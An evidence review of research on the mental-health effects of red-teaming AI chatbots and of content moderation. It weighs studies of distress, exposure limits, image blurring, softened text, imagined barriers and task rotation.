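One of the red-teamers in China felt guilty because he thought he was contributing to his colleagues' mental harm, in a team where everyone "just tries to stay strong". A red-teamer may produce something disturbing that a colleague then has to read or label, so the work can hurt a real person even when the person in the prompt is imaginary. An employer could reduce this guilt by limiting who has to see the output, but it would be false to reassure the red-teamer that nobody got hurt.

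### Before and after a 45-minute session

Kim and colleagues took the best measurements of how red-teaming affects mood. Their 20 participants filled in questionnaires immediately before and after trying to make a chatbot express stereotypes about graduates of regional universities like their own.

The table gives standardised changes, calculated as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A value of 1 means the average change was as large as the typical spread around it, so about five people in six would have moved in the same direction if the changes were normally distributed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the task had no effect on average.

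| Measure | Change after the task | Standardised size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative affect | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma against one's group | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Positive affect | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.71 |

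The rises in distress and negative affect are large and unlikely to be due to chance. When researchers test six outcomes, one may pass the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by luck, so a common correction lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The rise in awareness of stigma still passes, but the fall in collective self-esteem doesn't, which makes it less certain.

Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable and suggest that participants protected it by seeing their pain as a contribution to their community. They may be right, but the study was too small to show that self-esteem did not fall. The average fell slightly, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.18 to a fall of 0.72, so a moderate loss is still possible.

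Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the discriminatory replies instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt, tense, drained or ashamed, or feared their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, while four thought it was long enough. Some felt proud and hurt at the same time, so an employer can't assume a red-teamer who wants to continue is unharmed.

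The interviews suggest that much of the distress came from reading the model's output. One participant said it felt as though "the whole world" was speaking to her, because the model had learned from so many people. Several participants came to think that other people probably held the same views in private. Red-teamers who know more about how models work might find the replies less convincing, but could still be hurt by them.

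Writing the prompts also seems to have been painful for some participants. One whose attempts all failed still felt ashamed, because he had used his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to agree that he was inferior. Blurring or blocking the output would not have helped him. Another felt guilty about writing discriminatory prompts that went against her values, and about presenting other people's experiences as her own. These are only two people, but their accounts are the most direct evidence so far that writing a prompt can hurt regardless of the reply. Others found refusals comforting. One felt more relieved when an attack failed than when it worked, because she agreed with the chatbot's defence of people like her.

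Some of the rise in distress may have come from the difficulty of the task, which might have frustrated participants even if the subject had been harmless. They rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7. Those who were more frustrated also tended to have larger increases in negative affect, with a correlation of 0.54. With 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.79.

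The way Kim and colleagues chose participants also makes the results hard to apply to professionals. Of 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, to avoid reviving past trauma. Red-teamers who haven't been screened this way might react worse. But the researchers also looked for people who had already suffered from the stereotype, then asked them to provoke insults about themselves. Red-teamers who write about groups they don't belong to might be less distressed. Participants who were more satisfied with their university had smaller increases in distress, which suggests that their feelings about their own situation mattered.

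The study also doesn't show how long the effects lasted, because the researchers didn't measure participants again after the second set of questionnaires. Participants completed that set before a rest and an optional five-minute breathing exercise. The researchers offered contact details for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported continuing distress. That is mildly reassuring, but people don't always report distress unless asked.

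### Is the rise larger than in moderation?

*No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) simulated moderation by having 202 online participants judge 32 images, half of them clear violations such as pictures of dead bodies. Like Kim and colleagues' study, it measured negative affect with PANAS immediately before and after the task.

Dividing a t-value by the square root of the number of participants puts the two results on the same standardised scale. For red-teaming, the test of the change in negative affect gave a t-value of 4.45, so the standardised change is 4.45 / √20, or about 1.0. For moderation, the corresponding test gave an F-value of about 160. With only two measurements per person, F is the square of t, so the standardised change is about √(160 / 202), or 0.89.

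A rough standard error for each figure is √(1/n + d²/2n), where n is the number of people and d is the standardised change. That gives these 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Task | People | Standardised rise in negative affect | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | 1.0 | 0.46 to 1.53 |
| Simulated moderation (McDonough and colleagues) | 202 | 0.89 | 0.73 to 1.05 |

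The standardised rise was about 0.11 larger for red-teaming than for moderation, but the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.67, so red-teaming could have produced a much larger rise than moderation or a noticeably smaller one.

A larger study of red-teaming would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the standardised change depends on how much people's reactions vary as well as on how strong they are. Suppose negative affect rises by an average of five points in each of two groups. If the standard deviation of the changes is five points in one group and ten in the other, the standardised rises will be 1.0 and 0.5.

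The studies also differed in much more than whether participants wrote. The red-teamers worked in text on a stereotype about their own education that had already hurt them, and they had passed a screening for trauma symptoms. The simulated moderators were crowdworkers who looked at graphic photographs of other people, including corpses. These materials are upsetting in such different ways that neither result shows how one group would respond to the other's material. Neither study included a group that spent the same time on a harmless task.

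Reading hateful text can lower people's mood even if they write none of it. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) simulated hate speech moderation, and participants felt more negative emotion and fatigue afterwards in every version of the task. Some, and perhaps all, of the rise that Kim and colleagues measured could therefore have come from reading and judging the chatbot's replies.

### Allegations in court

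In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in California in January 2025, contractors allege that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, made them write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without proper psychological support. They say that the work caused conditions such as PTSD and that the company misled them about it when it hired them. Scale AI has said that it warns workers about sensitive material and lets them opt out.

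These allegations go further than any of the research findings, because they link a diagnosable illness to writing prompts for a living. But a complaint gives only one side's account and comes from people who believe the work harmed them, so it can't show how common such harm is. The outcome of the case may not show whether the prompts caused the illnesses either. Companies often settle without admitting fault, and a court can decide such a case on whether the workers were employees or had agreed to arbitration, without examining what made them ill.

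## Exposure limits

An exposure limit can only help moderators if less exposure leads to fewer symptoms. Three surveys have found that moderators who see distressing material more often also report more distress, but none tested a limit. A fourth study, which measured hours per day, found no clear link with symptoms.

### How distress varies with exposure

Spence's research group ran two of the surveys. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* reports the first, an anonymous online survey. Spence and DeMarco then repeated much of it at the single company they studied.

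| | Anonymous online survey | Single-company survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
| Healthy range on CORE-10 | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, which suggests depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low general wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Saw distressing material daily | 40.8% | 28.7% |

In the anonymous survey, 93.1 per cent of people fell outside the healthy range, but most of them had only low or mild distress. The share with moderate to severe distress was 34.6 per cent.

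The lower rate at the company may mean that the anonymous survey attracted people whom the job had harmed. But the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, and they had done the job for 21 months on average, compared with 52 among the survey's respondents.

Both surveys asked how often people came across something distressing at work. At the company, people who did so daily scored 8.68 points higher on the Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale than people who did so weekly or monthly, and 8.90 points higher than people who did so less often or never. Both gaps are large, at about 0.7 of a standard deviation (11.99 points). On CORE-10, the gaps were 4.49 and 4.68 points, or just over 0.6 of a standard deviation. Even so, 16 of the 46 people with daily exposure were in the healthy or low range for distress.

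Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with the least. That looks more like a step at daily exposure than a steady slope. The anonymous survey looks more like a slope:

| Secondary trauma score, compared with people who saw distressing material less than monthly | Anonymous survey | Company survey |
|---|---|---|
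| Weekly or monthly exposure | 4.3 points higher | 0.2 points higher |
| Daily exposure | 6.3 points higher | 8.9 points higher |

Neither survey was large enough to show whether the relationship is a step or a straight slope. Judging from the intervals that Spence and DeMarco give for the other comparisons, the 95 per cent interval around the 0.2-point difference is roughly −4.5 to 4.9. A straight slope might put the middle group about 4.5 points above the lowest, which is just inside that interval. In the anonymous survey, the interval for the middle group is −1.3 to 9.8, so a step is possible there too.

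The best exposure limit depends on how symptoms change with exposure. If they rise steadily, any reduction should help a little. If they jump when exposure becomes daily, cutting a moderator from five hours a day to three might achieve nothing, and whole days without distressing material would be better. The surveys also treat someone who sees one upsetting post a day as equally exposed as someone who watches six hours of violence, so they are little help in setting a limit in hours.

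Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on TikTok or on Meta's platforms. They measured exposure on seven levels, from rare to several times a day, and each step up was associated with a score 0.9 points higher on the CORE-10 distress scale. Moderators at the highest level would therefore score about 5.4 points more than those at the lowest. This calculation assumed that every step adds the same amount, so it can't show whether distress rises steadily with exposure.

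Exposure also seems to explain only part of these moderators' distress. They averaged 21.9 on CORE-10, compared with 10.7 at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied. Going from the lowest to the highest level on the exposure scale would account for only half of that gap of about 11 points. In interviews, moderators also blamed expired work permits, low pay and constant surveillance.

Former moderators no longer see the material at work, which is the strictest exposure limit possible. Yet after adjustment for other factors, they scored 3.7 points higher on CORE-10 than current moderators, and the time since they left made no clear difference. They may have left because they were already ill, and those without another job were more distressed. But if the harm does outlast the work, a cap on exposure would have to start early. Abdelkadir and colleagues recommend regular assessments and less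 exposure for workers who show distress, but for some of these workers the reduction may come too late.

### What happens when researchers count hours

A time cap limits hours of exposure per day, which Gauthier and colleagues measured directly. Among the 90 international moderators who reported a qualifying trauma, each extra daily hour with distressing material was associated with a PTSD score 0.64 points higher (95 per cent interval −0.64 to 1.91), on a questionnaire where a score of 27.5 suggests probable PTSD. If the link were causal, cutting someone's exposure from five hours to two would lower their score by about two points, but the data are consistent with anything from a rise of two points to a fall of nearly six.

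The result for depression was similarly small and uncertain, as were both results in the American sample. In that sample, hours at the start of the study didn't predict symptoms three months later either.

Gauthier and colleagues suspect that employers' caps on hours hid a stronger relationship. Most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, so the study could show little about the effects of eight. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the caps from reported hours rather than documenting them. The American moderators averaged 4.7 hours with a standard deviation of 2.6, so some must have spent well over four. The American analysis also included data labellers and support staff, who saw much less distressing material, and including them should have made any effect of hours easier to detect.

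A more serious problem is that the analysis controlled for how many intrusive memories people had and how distressing the worst one was. If long hours cause PTSD by producing distressing intrusive memories, this adjustment would remove much of the effect. The weak result for hours is therefore not good evidence that a cap on hours would fail.

### Why the surveys can't show that a cap would help

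Distress may raise the amount of exposure that moderators report. The surveys by Spence's group left moderators to judge what counted as distressing, although the anonymous survey defined it as something "the average person might find upsetting". A moderator who is already struggling may be upset by more posts and remember more of them. If so, a cap on exposure wouldn't remove the cause of the distress.

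Employers who expose people to more distressing material may also treat them worse in other ways. The anonymous survey asked whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback about how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. When the researchers added these answers to the analysis, the gap in secondary trauma scores between moderators with daily exposure and those with rare exposure fell from 6.3 points to 1.7, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Frequency of exposure had explained about a further 2 per cent of the variation in scores, and the three workplace answers explained another 23 per cent.

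The paper concludes that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of exposure. That may be true, but the analysis didn't test whether exposure harmed well-supported moderators less than others. The gap could have shrunk because unsupportive employers also assign more distressing material, in which case capping exposure would do little on its own. Alternatively, heavy exposure may make people withdraw from their colleagues and feel guilty about resting, and a cap could help with both.

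Survey results may also understate the effect of exposure. Moderators who can't bear it daily may quit or ask for an easier queue, leaving the hardier ones to answer the survey.

A study that followed the same people as their exposure changed would address some of these problems. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes such long-term research on moderators as limited and draws guidance from journalism, social work and emergency dispatch. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies of what happens when employers change workloads or introduce exposure limits. Without such studies, the case for a cap rests on the plausible but untested assumption that lower exposure explains why people who see less are better off.

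### How a cap could go wrong

A cap on hours might not reduce the amount of material a moderator sees. Companies often set targets for speed or volume, and one moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues about a target of around 20 reported videos an hour. Suppose a moderator has to review 120 videos in six hours. If the employer cuts the time to three hours but keeps the daily target, the moderator sees the same videos at twice the speed. A fair test of a cap would keep the hourly target the same and fill the remaining time with harmless work at the same pay.

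When a platform limits each moderator's exposure, someone else has to review the remaining material. Suppose a platform has 40 hours of distressing material to review each day. Ten moderators could review four hours each, or twenty could review two. If every hour does the same harm, hiring more people spreads the harm without reducing the total. If the fourth hour does much more harm than the first, the two-hour limit reduces the total. But if the first few exposures do most of the harm, doubling the number of people could increase it. Shorter shifts therefore don't necessarily reduce overall harm, though sharing the burden may still be fairer.

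Breaks are a more modest limit. In the anonymous survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher on CORE-10 than those who didn't. Compulsory breaks might help because nobody has to ask for them or feel guilty about taking them. However, the survey didn't measure how many breaks people took, and feeling unable to stop may itself be a symptom of distress.

### Would an hours cap affect red-teamers?

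Long sessions were still common in the early 2020s, whatever caps employers had adopted. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite accounts of African moderators reviewing disturbing content for eight to ten hours a day. In the AURA survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 45 per cent of content workers worked with content for more than four hours a day without a break. The median for all workers was 3.5 hours without a break.

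A two-hour limit on sessions would cut the typical content worker's session from three and a half hours to two, but it would change nothing for most red-teamers, whose typical session was already only an hour and a half. A weekly limit of 20 hours wouldn't affect most of them either, because their typical week was 15 hours.

The survey's nine red-teamers are too few to base a policy on, and its figures date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest that red-teamers' hours were short because the job was so new. If companies have since turned red-teaming into full-time work, the same caps might now have an effect. The survey can't show where to set them, because its results on hours and sleep are unclear.

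The red-teamer whose team was always overbooked said the team already limited its weekly sessions, apparently for scheduling reasons. A limit like this protects people only if the company delays a release or hires more staff when the sessions run out, instead of asking the team to fit more into each session.

### What counts as a dose for a writer

A moderator's exposure is fairly easy to log, because it begins when an item appears on the screen and ends when the moderator closes it. A red-teamer's exposure is harder to log. Someone may spend a morning reading extremist blogs to learn how a character talks, then an hour writing as that character. A timer in the chat window would record only the hour of writing, so a cap based on it would not limit the reading, even if that was the worst part of the day.

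An alternative is to limit the number of harmful outputs that red-teamers read, but this could increase the amount they write. With a limit of ten harmful outputs, someone testing a weak model that produces one for every second prompt would stop after 20 prompts. Someone testing a well-defended model that produces one for every 20 prompts would have to write 200, ten times as many, to reach the same limit. The limit would also never apply to people whose attempts all fail, like the participant in Kim and colleagues' study who was ashamed of what he had written even though the chatbot never agreed with him.

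A cap on prompts would deal with that problem but create others. A one-line request for an insult and a page of carefully written grooming would each count as one prompt. Red-teamers who were running out of prompts might make each one longer and nastier to improve its chances of working. The cap would also count many harmless turns in which the writer is only leading the model towards the subject.

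Who wrote the prompt also matters. One red-teamer who ran prompts from a prepared list told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to be able to think "I didn't come up with this". An employer could therefore set a separate limit on writing original prompts and have red-teamers run prepared ones for the rest of their time. This would reduce how much harmful material they write but not how much they read, and someone would still have to write the prepared prompts.

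Red-teamers' exposure is hardest to limit after work, when they can still think of new ways to get a model to describe abuse, whereas moderators can't review new material once they leave. An employer can't control when these ideas occur, but it could ask red-teamers how often they have them and tell them plainly that nobody expects them to write prompts in their own time.

The workers in AURA favoured measures that combine how severe the material is with how much of it they see and for how long. In the workshops, inaccurate measurement of productivity or exposure was one of the six problems that drew the strongest agreement. A combined score makes sense, but it requires choosing weights. Counting an hour on the worst material as five hours on the mildest, for example, treats the two as equally harmful, and no study of red-teamers has tested this. Until one does, it would be safer to record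 hours, prompts, outputs and research separately than to combine them.

### What a limit would do for red-teamers

If reading the output causes the harm, an exposure limit should be about as effective for red-teamers as for moderators. The limit would need to cover rereading too, because cutting an hour of prompting would achieve less if the red-teamer spent that hour marking up transcripts.

Guilt about writing harmful prompts may not depend much on how many someone writes. Someone who has written one convincing threat against a child may feel as ashamed as someone who has written 30, because they are troubled that they were able to do it. If so, a daily cap would reduce how often people feel guilty but would not prevent the guilt. The right to refuse certain subjects could help more, because it lets people avoid the prompts that would trouble them most. But if guilt builds up with each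 prompt, or as people get better at writing them, a cap on original writing might slow that buildup.

For red-teamers who write in character, the number of days spent in the same role may matter more than the hours per day. Someone who writes as the same abuser for 90 minutes every day for six weeks would stay within most caps on hours. A limit on consecutive days in one role would address this more directly, although nobody has shown how many days are too many.

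A strict cut-off could also leave red-teamers thinking about an attack all evening if they have to stop just as it begins to work. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study were disappointed to stop. Letting people finish the attempt, within reason, would reduce that risk.

### How to test a limit

For moderators, the best test of an exposure limit would randomly assign some teams to a cap of, say, two hours of distressing material a day, while others carried on as usual. Everyone would keep the same pay and hourly targets. Researchers would measure symptoms before the change and again after three and six months, and follow up people who left. If a company wouldn't agree to random assignment, it could introduce the cap at different sites on different dates and compare sites that had the cap with those still waiting for it.

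Such a trial would need about 210 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point benefit on CORE-10. This estimate, 16 × (7.2 / 2)², uses the standard deviation of 7.2 from Spence and DeMarco's survey. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would require more people, because people on the same team tend to have similar scores.

Few companies employ that many red-teamers, but a smaller study could compare each person with themselves, over some weeks under a tight limit and some under a loose one, in random order. If the benefit were half as large as the typical variation in people's responses to the change, about 32 people would be enough to detect it. This design suits outcomes that change quickly, such as daily guilt, sleep and intrusive memories. It wouldn't work well for moral injury, because guilt from the loose weeks could carry over into the tight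 ones.

The same study could show what to limit. In some weeks, red-teamers would write their own prompts for two hours a day. In others, they would write for one hour and run prepared prompts for the other, with the amount and severity of the output kept the same. If they felt less guilty in the weeks with less writing, the employer should cap the time they spend writing their own prompts. If only shorter days helped, an ordinary cap on hours would be enough.

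## Blurring, imagined shields and other ways to soften the material

Softening tools are meant to make each harmful item less upsetting, while exposure limits reduce how much harmful material a worker sees. Meta, for example, lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. These tools are easier to test than limits because researchers can assign them at random and measure people's mood within the hour. Most of the experiments found that softening did not reduce negative emotion, but most of the participants were online crowdworkers who had never moderated content.

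### Greyscale and blurring

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) studied working moderators in Google's live review queues. The moderators spent two weeks on unaltered images, then two weeks on greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people), and could call up the original when needed. According to *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), greyscale raised positive affect in this study, blurring lowered it, and neither changed negative affect. Moderators said that greyscale lessened the impact of the images but that the blur was frustrating to work with.

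This is the most realistic of the experiments, but it compared moderators only with themselves. Those who switched to greyscale may have felt better because the queue was milder that fortnight, or because they expected the change to help. The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in negative affect, especially with blurring.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) gave people more control over the blur. They had crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each judge nine images, a mix of pornography, violence and harmless pictures. Some people saw clear images, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they couldn't change. The rest started with a strong blur that they could adjust with a slider, remove patch by patch with clicks, or lift briefly from part of the image by hovering the mouse over it.

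Accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower with a medium fixed blur than with clear images, and 26.9 points lower with a strong one. People who could adjust the blur were about as accurate as those who saw clear images. Adjusting it by hovering also seemed to make the work less tiring. Of those who did so, 18 per cent said a job like this would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw clear images. Clicking seemed to make the work more tiring, at 51 per cent, perhaps because it took so much effort.

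Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, but the evidence for it is thin. Judging by the percentages, only 30 to 40 people tried each design. After about 15 minutes of the work, participants answered questions about exhaustion by imagining it as their job. The researchers compared five kinds of blur with clear images on several measures of wellbeing. The clearest benefits were lower exhaustion with hovering and higher positive affect with the slider. Negative affect hardly differed between the designs.

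Lewitzka and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test. They randomly assigned 309 crowdworkers to judge 32 images in colour, in greyscale or with a fixed blur, using rules based on Facebook's. Most of the images were disturbing, and some showed dead bodies or torture. About 8 per cent of participants said they had worked as moderators, though some may have meant removing spam. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

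Neither greyscale nor blurring detectably changed positive affect, negative affect, anxiety or intrusive memories. With about 100 people in each group, the results make it unlikely that either tool reduced the rise in negative affect by more than about 0.4 of a standard deviation, less than half the 0.89 rise McDonough and colleagues measured in a similar task. A smaller benefit is still possible. The blur group reported 42 per cent more intrusions than the group who saw clear images, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 6 per cent fewer to 112 per cent more.

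Real moderators can usually choose whether to soften an image, so Lewitzka and colleagues repeated the task with 365 people who picked their own format. Seventy per cent kept the images clear, and half of this group said they wanted to judge the images accurately. The people who chose greyscale or blur had about as many intrusions as those who kept the images clear (8.8 compared with 9.2) and a similar rise in anxiety, but they rated their intrusions as more distressing. This doesn't show that softening made things worse, because people who are easily upset may have been more likely to choose it, and they might have felt worse still with clear images.

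One possible reason for these results is that people imagine what they can't see. The people randomly assigned to blurred images averaged 3.8 on a four-point scale of how hard they tried to imagine the missing details. Another possible reason is that the blur was too weak. Lewitzka and colleagues set it so that people could still tell what each image showed, and someone who can recognise a corpse through a blur may be nearly as upset as someone who sees it clearly. A stronger blur might protect people better, but Das and colleagues' results suggest that it would also cause many more mistakes.

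Adjustable blur could avoid this trade-off, because people could keep most of an image strongly blurred and uncover only the part they need. Lewitzka and colleagues didn't test adjustable blur, so their results don't contradict those of Das and colleagues. Changing the style of an image more drastically might also help. Park et al. cite a study of unpleasant videos in which people found that a cartoon filter helped reduce their negative emotions. Lewitzka and colleagues describe another study in which artistic filters made surgical images seem less repulsive, although the participants saw both versions and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

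### Softening hateful text

Much of what red-teamers read is text, which a blur would make unreadable. Park et al. tested changes to the words instead. They asked 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated online communities, to judge 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group of 20 saw the original comments. A second saw them with a grey box over the name of the people being attacked. A third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive phrases, written by a language model. The last group saw both changes and could click to see the original words.

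The changes made the comments seem less hateful. People who read the originals rated the hateful comments 3.94 on average on a five-point scale, while the averages in the other three groups were between 3.56 and 3.66. But mood fell by similar amounts in all four groups. On a scale from −24 to 24 that subtracts negative feelings from positive ones, the average dropped by 10.1 points with the originals, 8.0 with hidden targets, 10.2 with paraphrases and 10.7 with both. Fatigue also rose in every group, with no significant difference between them.

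With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large benefit, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The paraphrases also slowed people down, taking 25 or 26 minutes to finish compared with 18 for the original comments. If the extra time tired people, it could have cancelled out a benefit from the milder wording. Paraphrases would also lower the hourly pay of moderators who are paid by the comment.

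Three quarters of the people asked about the paraphrases agreed that these had protected their wellbeing. Lewitzka and colleagues found the same mismatch between people's beliefs and their scores on the mood scales. Two thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less upsetting. An employer who only asked workers whether they liked these tools would probably conclude that the tools work.

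The workers may still have noticed an effect that the mood scales missed. Some of Park et al.'s participants said that hiding the target or softening the language kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices. One participant who read the original comments began to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong. The study didn't measure attitudes before and after, so it can't show whether the softened text prevented this. Changes in attitude would be worth measuring in red-teamers who study extremist writing, since some moderators have come to share the fringe views they review.

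### Imagining bulletproof glass

Some guides advise journalists to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. In 2025, Pendse and colleagues suggested this to red-teamers, along with imagining a raincoat, as a ritual for the start and end of a session. The following year, McDonough and colleagues published an experiment on the imagined glass and found little sign that it helps.

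They recruited 202 crowdworkers, 13 of whom had moderated content before, and randomly assigned 100 of them to imagine the glass. These participants first described how the glass would look in front of their own screen, and got three reminders during the task. Everyone did the same simulated moderation task, then recorded their intrusions for five minutes, as in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments.

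| Outcome | No glass | Imagined glass |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in five minutes | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Anxiety, from 6 to 24 | Rose from 9.1 to 14.3 | Rose from 9.4 to 14.2 |
| Negative affect, from 10 to 50 | Rose from 12.1 to 17.5 | Rose from 12.6 to 17.7 |
| Positive affect, from 10 to 50 | Fell from 30.1 to 24.6 | Fell from 30.5 to 24.1 |
| Vividness of intrusions, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Unwantedness of intrusions, from 1 to 7 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
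| Distress from intrusions, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Imagining the glass made no significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusions, but people who imagined it rated their intrusions as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive. They also reported less distress, though that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.068).

Even the difference in vividness may not mean that the glass made anyone's memories fainter, because only people who had at least one intrusion rated vividness. The published statistics imply that 80 of the 100 people who imagined the glass gave ratings, compared with 68 of the 102 who didn't. If the glass group included more people with only faint intrusions, its average would be lower even if the glass didn't change how vivid any memory was.

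McDonough and colleagues suggest that the glass failed because it didn't make people feel further from the images. Both groups already felt fairly distant, and one participant wrote, "I felt safe because it's over a computer." Other ways of creating distance have worked better. In an analysis of 100 studies that the researchers cite, techniques such as taking a few steps back from a memory, or thinking about oneself in the third person, reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation on average. They suggest testing whether moderators would benefit from imagining the images moving away.

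Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass thought it had helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 among the other 60. The people most upset by the images may have been the most eager to believe that something was protecting them. McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique, partly because it could give workers a false sense of protection. Their advice is sensible for employers, who might otherwise offer the technique instead of shorter sessions or better support.

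The experiment doesn't exactly test Pendse and colleagues' suggestion, because they describe a ritual before and after the work, whereas participants imagined the glass while looking at the images. A ritual might help someone notice that the working day is over, even if the imagined object does nothing. The experiment also lasted only one session and measured intrusions only within minutes of it, so it can't show what months of practice would do.

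Teaching people how to manage their reactions may work better than asking them to picture a barrier. Some social media sites cover disturbing images with a blur and a warning. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* reports that these screens don't reduce distress on their own, but that adding instructions for managing emotions does. People learned to distract themselves or to think about an image in a less upsetting way before they saw negative images. The research was about social media in general, so moderators who see hundreds of images a day might not have time to follow the instructions for each one.

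### Pleasant images and visual games

Employers could also leave the material as it is and try to improve people's mood during breaks. *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested this on more than 300 experienced moderators, who judged 200 made-up social media posts. During breaks, some looked at pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes.

The pictures in Cook and colleagues' study did not help. McDonough and colleagues write that the pictures increased stress and emotional distress, while Park et al. write only that they had no positive effect. Cook and colleagues emphasise that people who had been moderators for longer had a worse experience, and suggest that compassion fatigue may be involved. If so, a picture of a baby animal could well be a poor choice for someone already worn out by caring. However, Park et al. cite a study in which videos of landscapes and baby animals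 reduced negative emotions in people labelling footage of car accidents. Pleasant images may therefore help some newcomers, but there is little reason to expect them to help people who have done the job for years.

Pendse and colleagues similarly propose regularly reminding red-teamers of the creative and useful things people make with AI. The reminders are meant to correct the impression that the models produce nothing but abuse, not to cheer people up. They might help a red-teamer who has become cynical about the technology, but would probably do less for one who feels guilty, because seeing what other people have made doesn't change what the red-teamer wrote.

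A visual game such as Tetris is meant to affect memory rather than mood. In theory, fitting shapes together uses the same mental resources as picturing a scene, so playing soon after seeing something distressing could make the image less likely to return. If this works, it should help moderators and red-teamers who look at images. It might help less when a red-teamer keeps remembering a sentence they wrote, unless the sentence also brings a picture to mind. A trial would need to record memories of words and images separately.

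### Which parts of red-teaming the tools can reach

Most softening tools change material that already exists, so they can soften what a red-teamer finds during research and what the model returns, but not a prompt the red-teamer is still writing.

| Tool | Research | Writing the prompt | Reading the reply | Grading the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale or blur | Images and video | No | Images and video | Until a hidden detail matters |
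| Muted sound | Recordings | No | Voice and video | Until the voice itself matters |
| Softened wording | Text | No | Text | Until the exact words matter |
| Imagined glass | Possible, but without proven benefit | Possible, but untested | Possible, but without proven benefit | Possible, but without proven benefit |

Images are the easiest material to soften. An employer could blur every image that a model returns and let red-teamers uncover parts of it by hovering over them, as in Das and colleagues' design. Often red-teamers would need to see only enough to tell whether the model had refused. But if people undo the benefit of blurring by imagining the details, red-teamers can do so more easily because they wrote the description.

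Sound may matter even more. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators find media much more upsetting with the sound on, and that some mute it or shrink the picture. These are moderators' own accounts, not results from a controlled trial. A red-teamer testing a voice model could read a transcript of its replies, but would still have to listen to test whether the model could sound like a frightened child. They may also have to speak the prompts aloud. Muting the replies doesn't help with that, and saying a threat in a convincing voice is closer to acting than typing it is.

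Park et al.'s changes made hateful comments seem less severe. That helps if the aim is to protect the reader, but similar changes could lead red-teamers to underrate the harm when they grade a model's replies. Red-teamers also need the exact words to decide what to try next, especially in a long conversation where each prompt builds on the last reply. It would be safer for software to show first whether the model had complied, so that they could skip the full text of attempts that didn't need a closer look.

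Software could also hide a finished prompt, which would spare red-teamers some rereading when they annotate a conversation, but they would still have to write the prompt first.

The nearest thing to softening the writing itself would be to let red-teamers type neutral labels, such as "insult" or "group A", and have software insert the real words just before sending the prompt. This might help most when the target is a group the writer belongs to. One of Park et al.'s participants said that hate speech about her own gender would hurt more if she could see who it was aimed at. Labels would help less with subtle attempts at grooming or manipulation, where the harm lies in the whole conversation rather than in single words. They might not reduce guilt either, since the writer still decides what to ask for. An employer could test the labels by having red-teamers alternate weekly between labels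 and full wording, and asking them each evening how guilty they felt and whether any of their prompts had come back to mind.

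## Rotation between tasks

Employers can rotate people between kinds of harmful material, between severe and mild material, or away from harmful material altogether. A moderator who moves from videos of beheadings to child abuse gets no rest from harmful material, while one who spends a month updating training manuals does. Researchers and companies have recommended several forms of rotation, but no study appears to have measured moderators' symptoms under any of them.

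### What rotation is for

Rotating between kinds of harmful material mainly prevents monotony. It also reduces the time someone spends on any one subject, but not their total hours with harmful material, so it can help only if a long stretch on one subject does more harm than the same hours spread over several.

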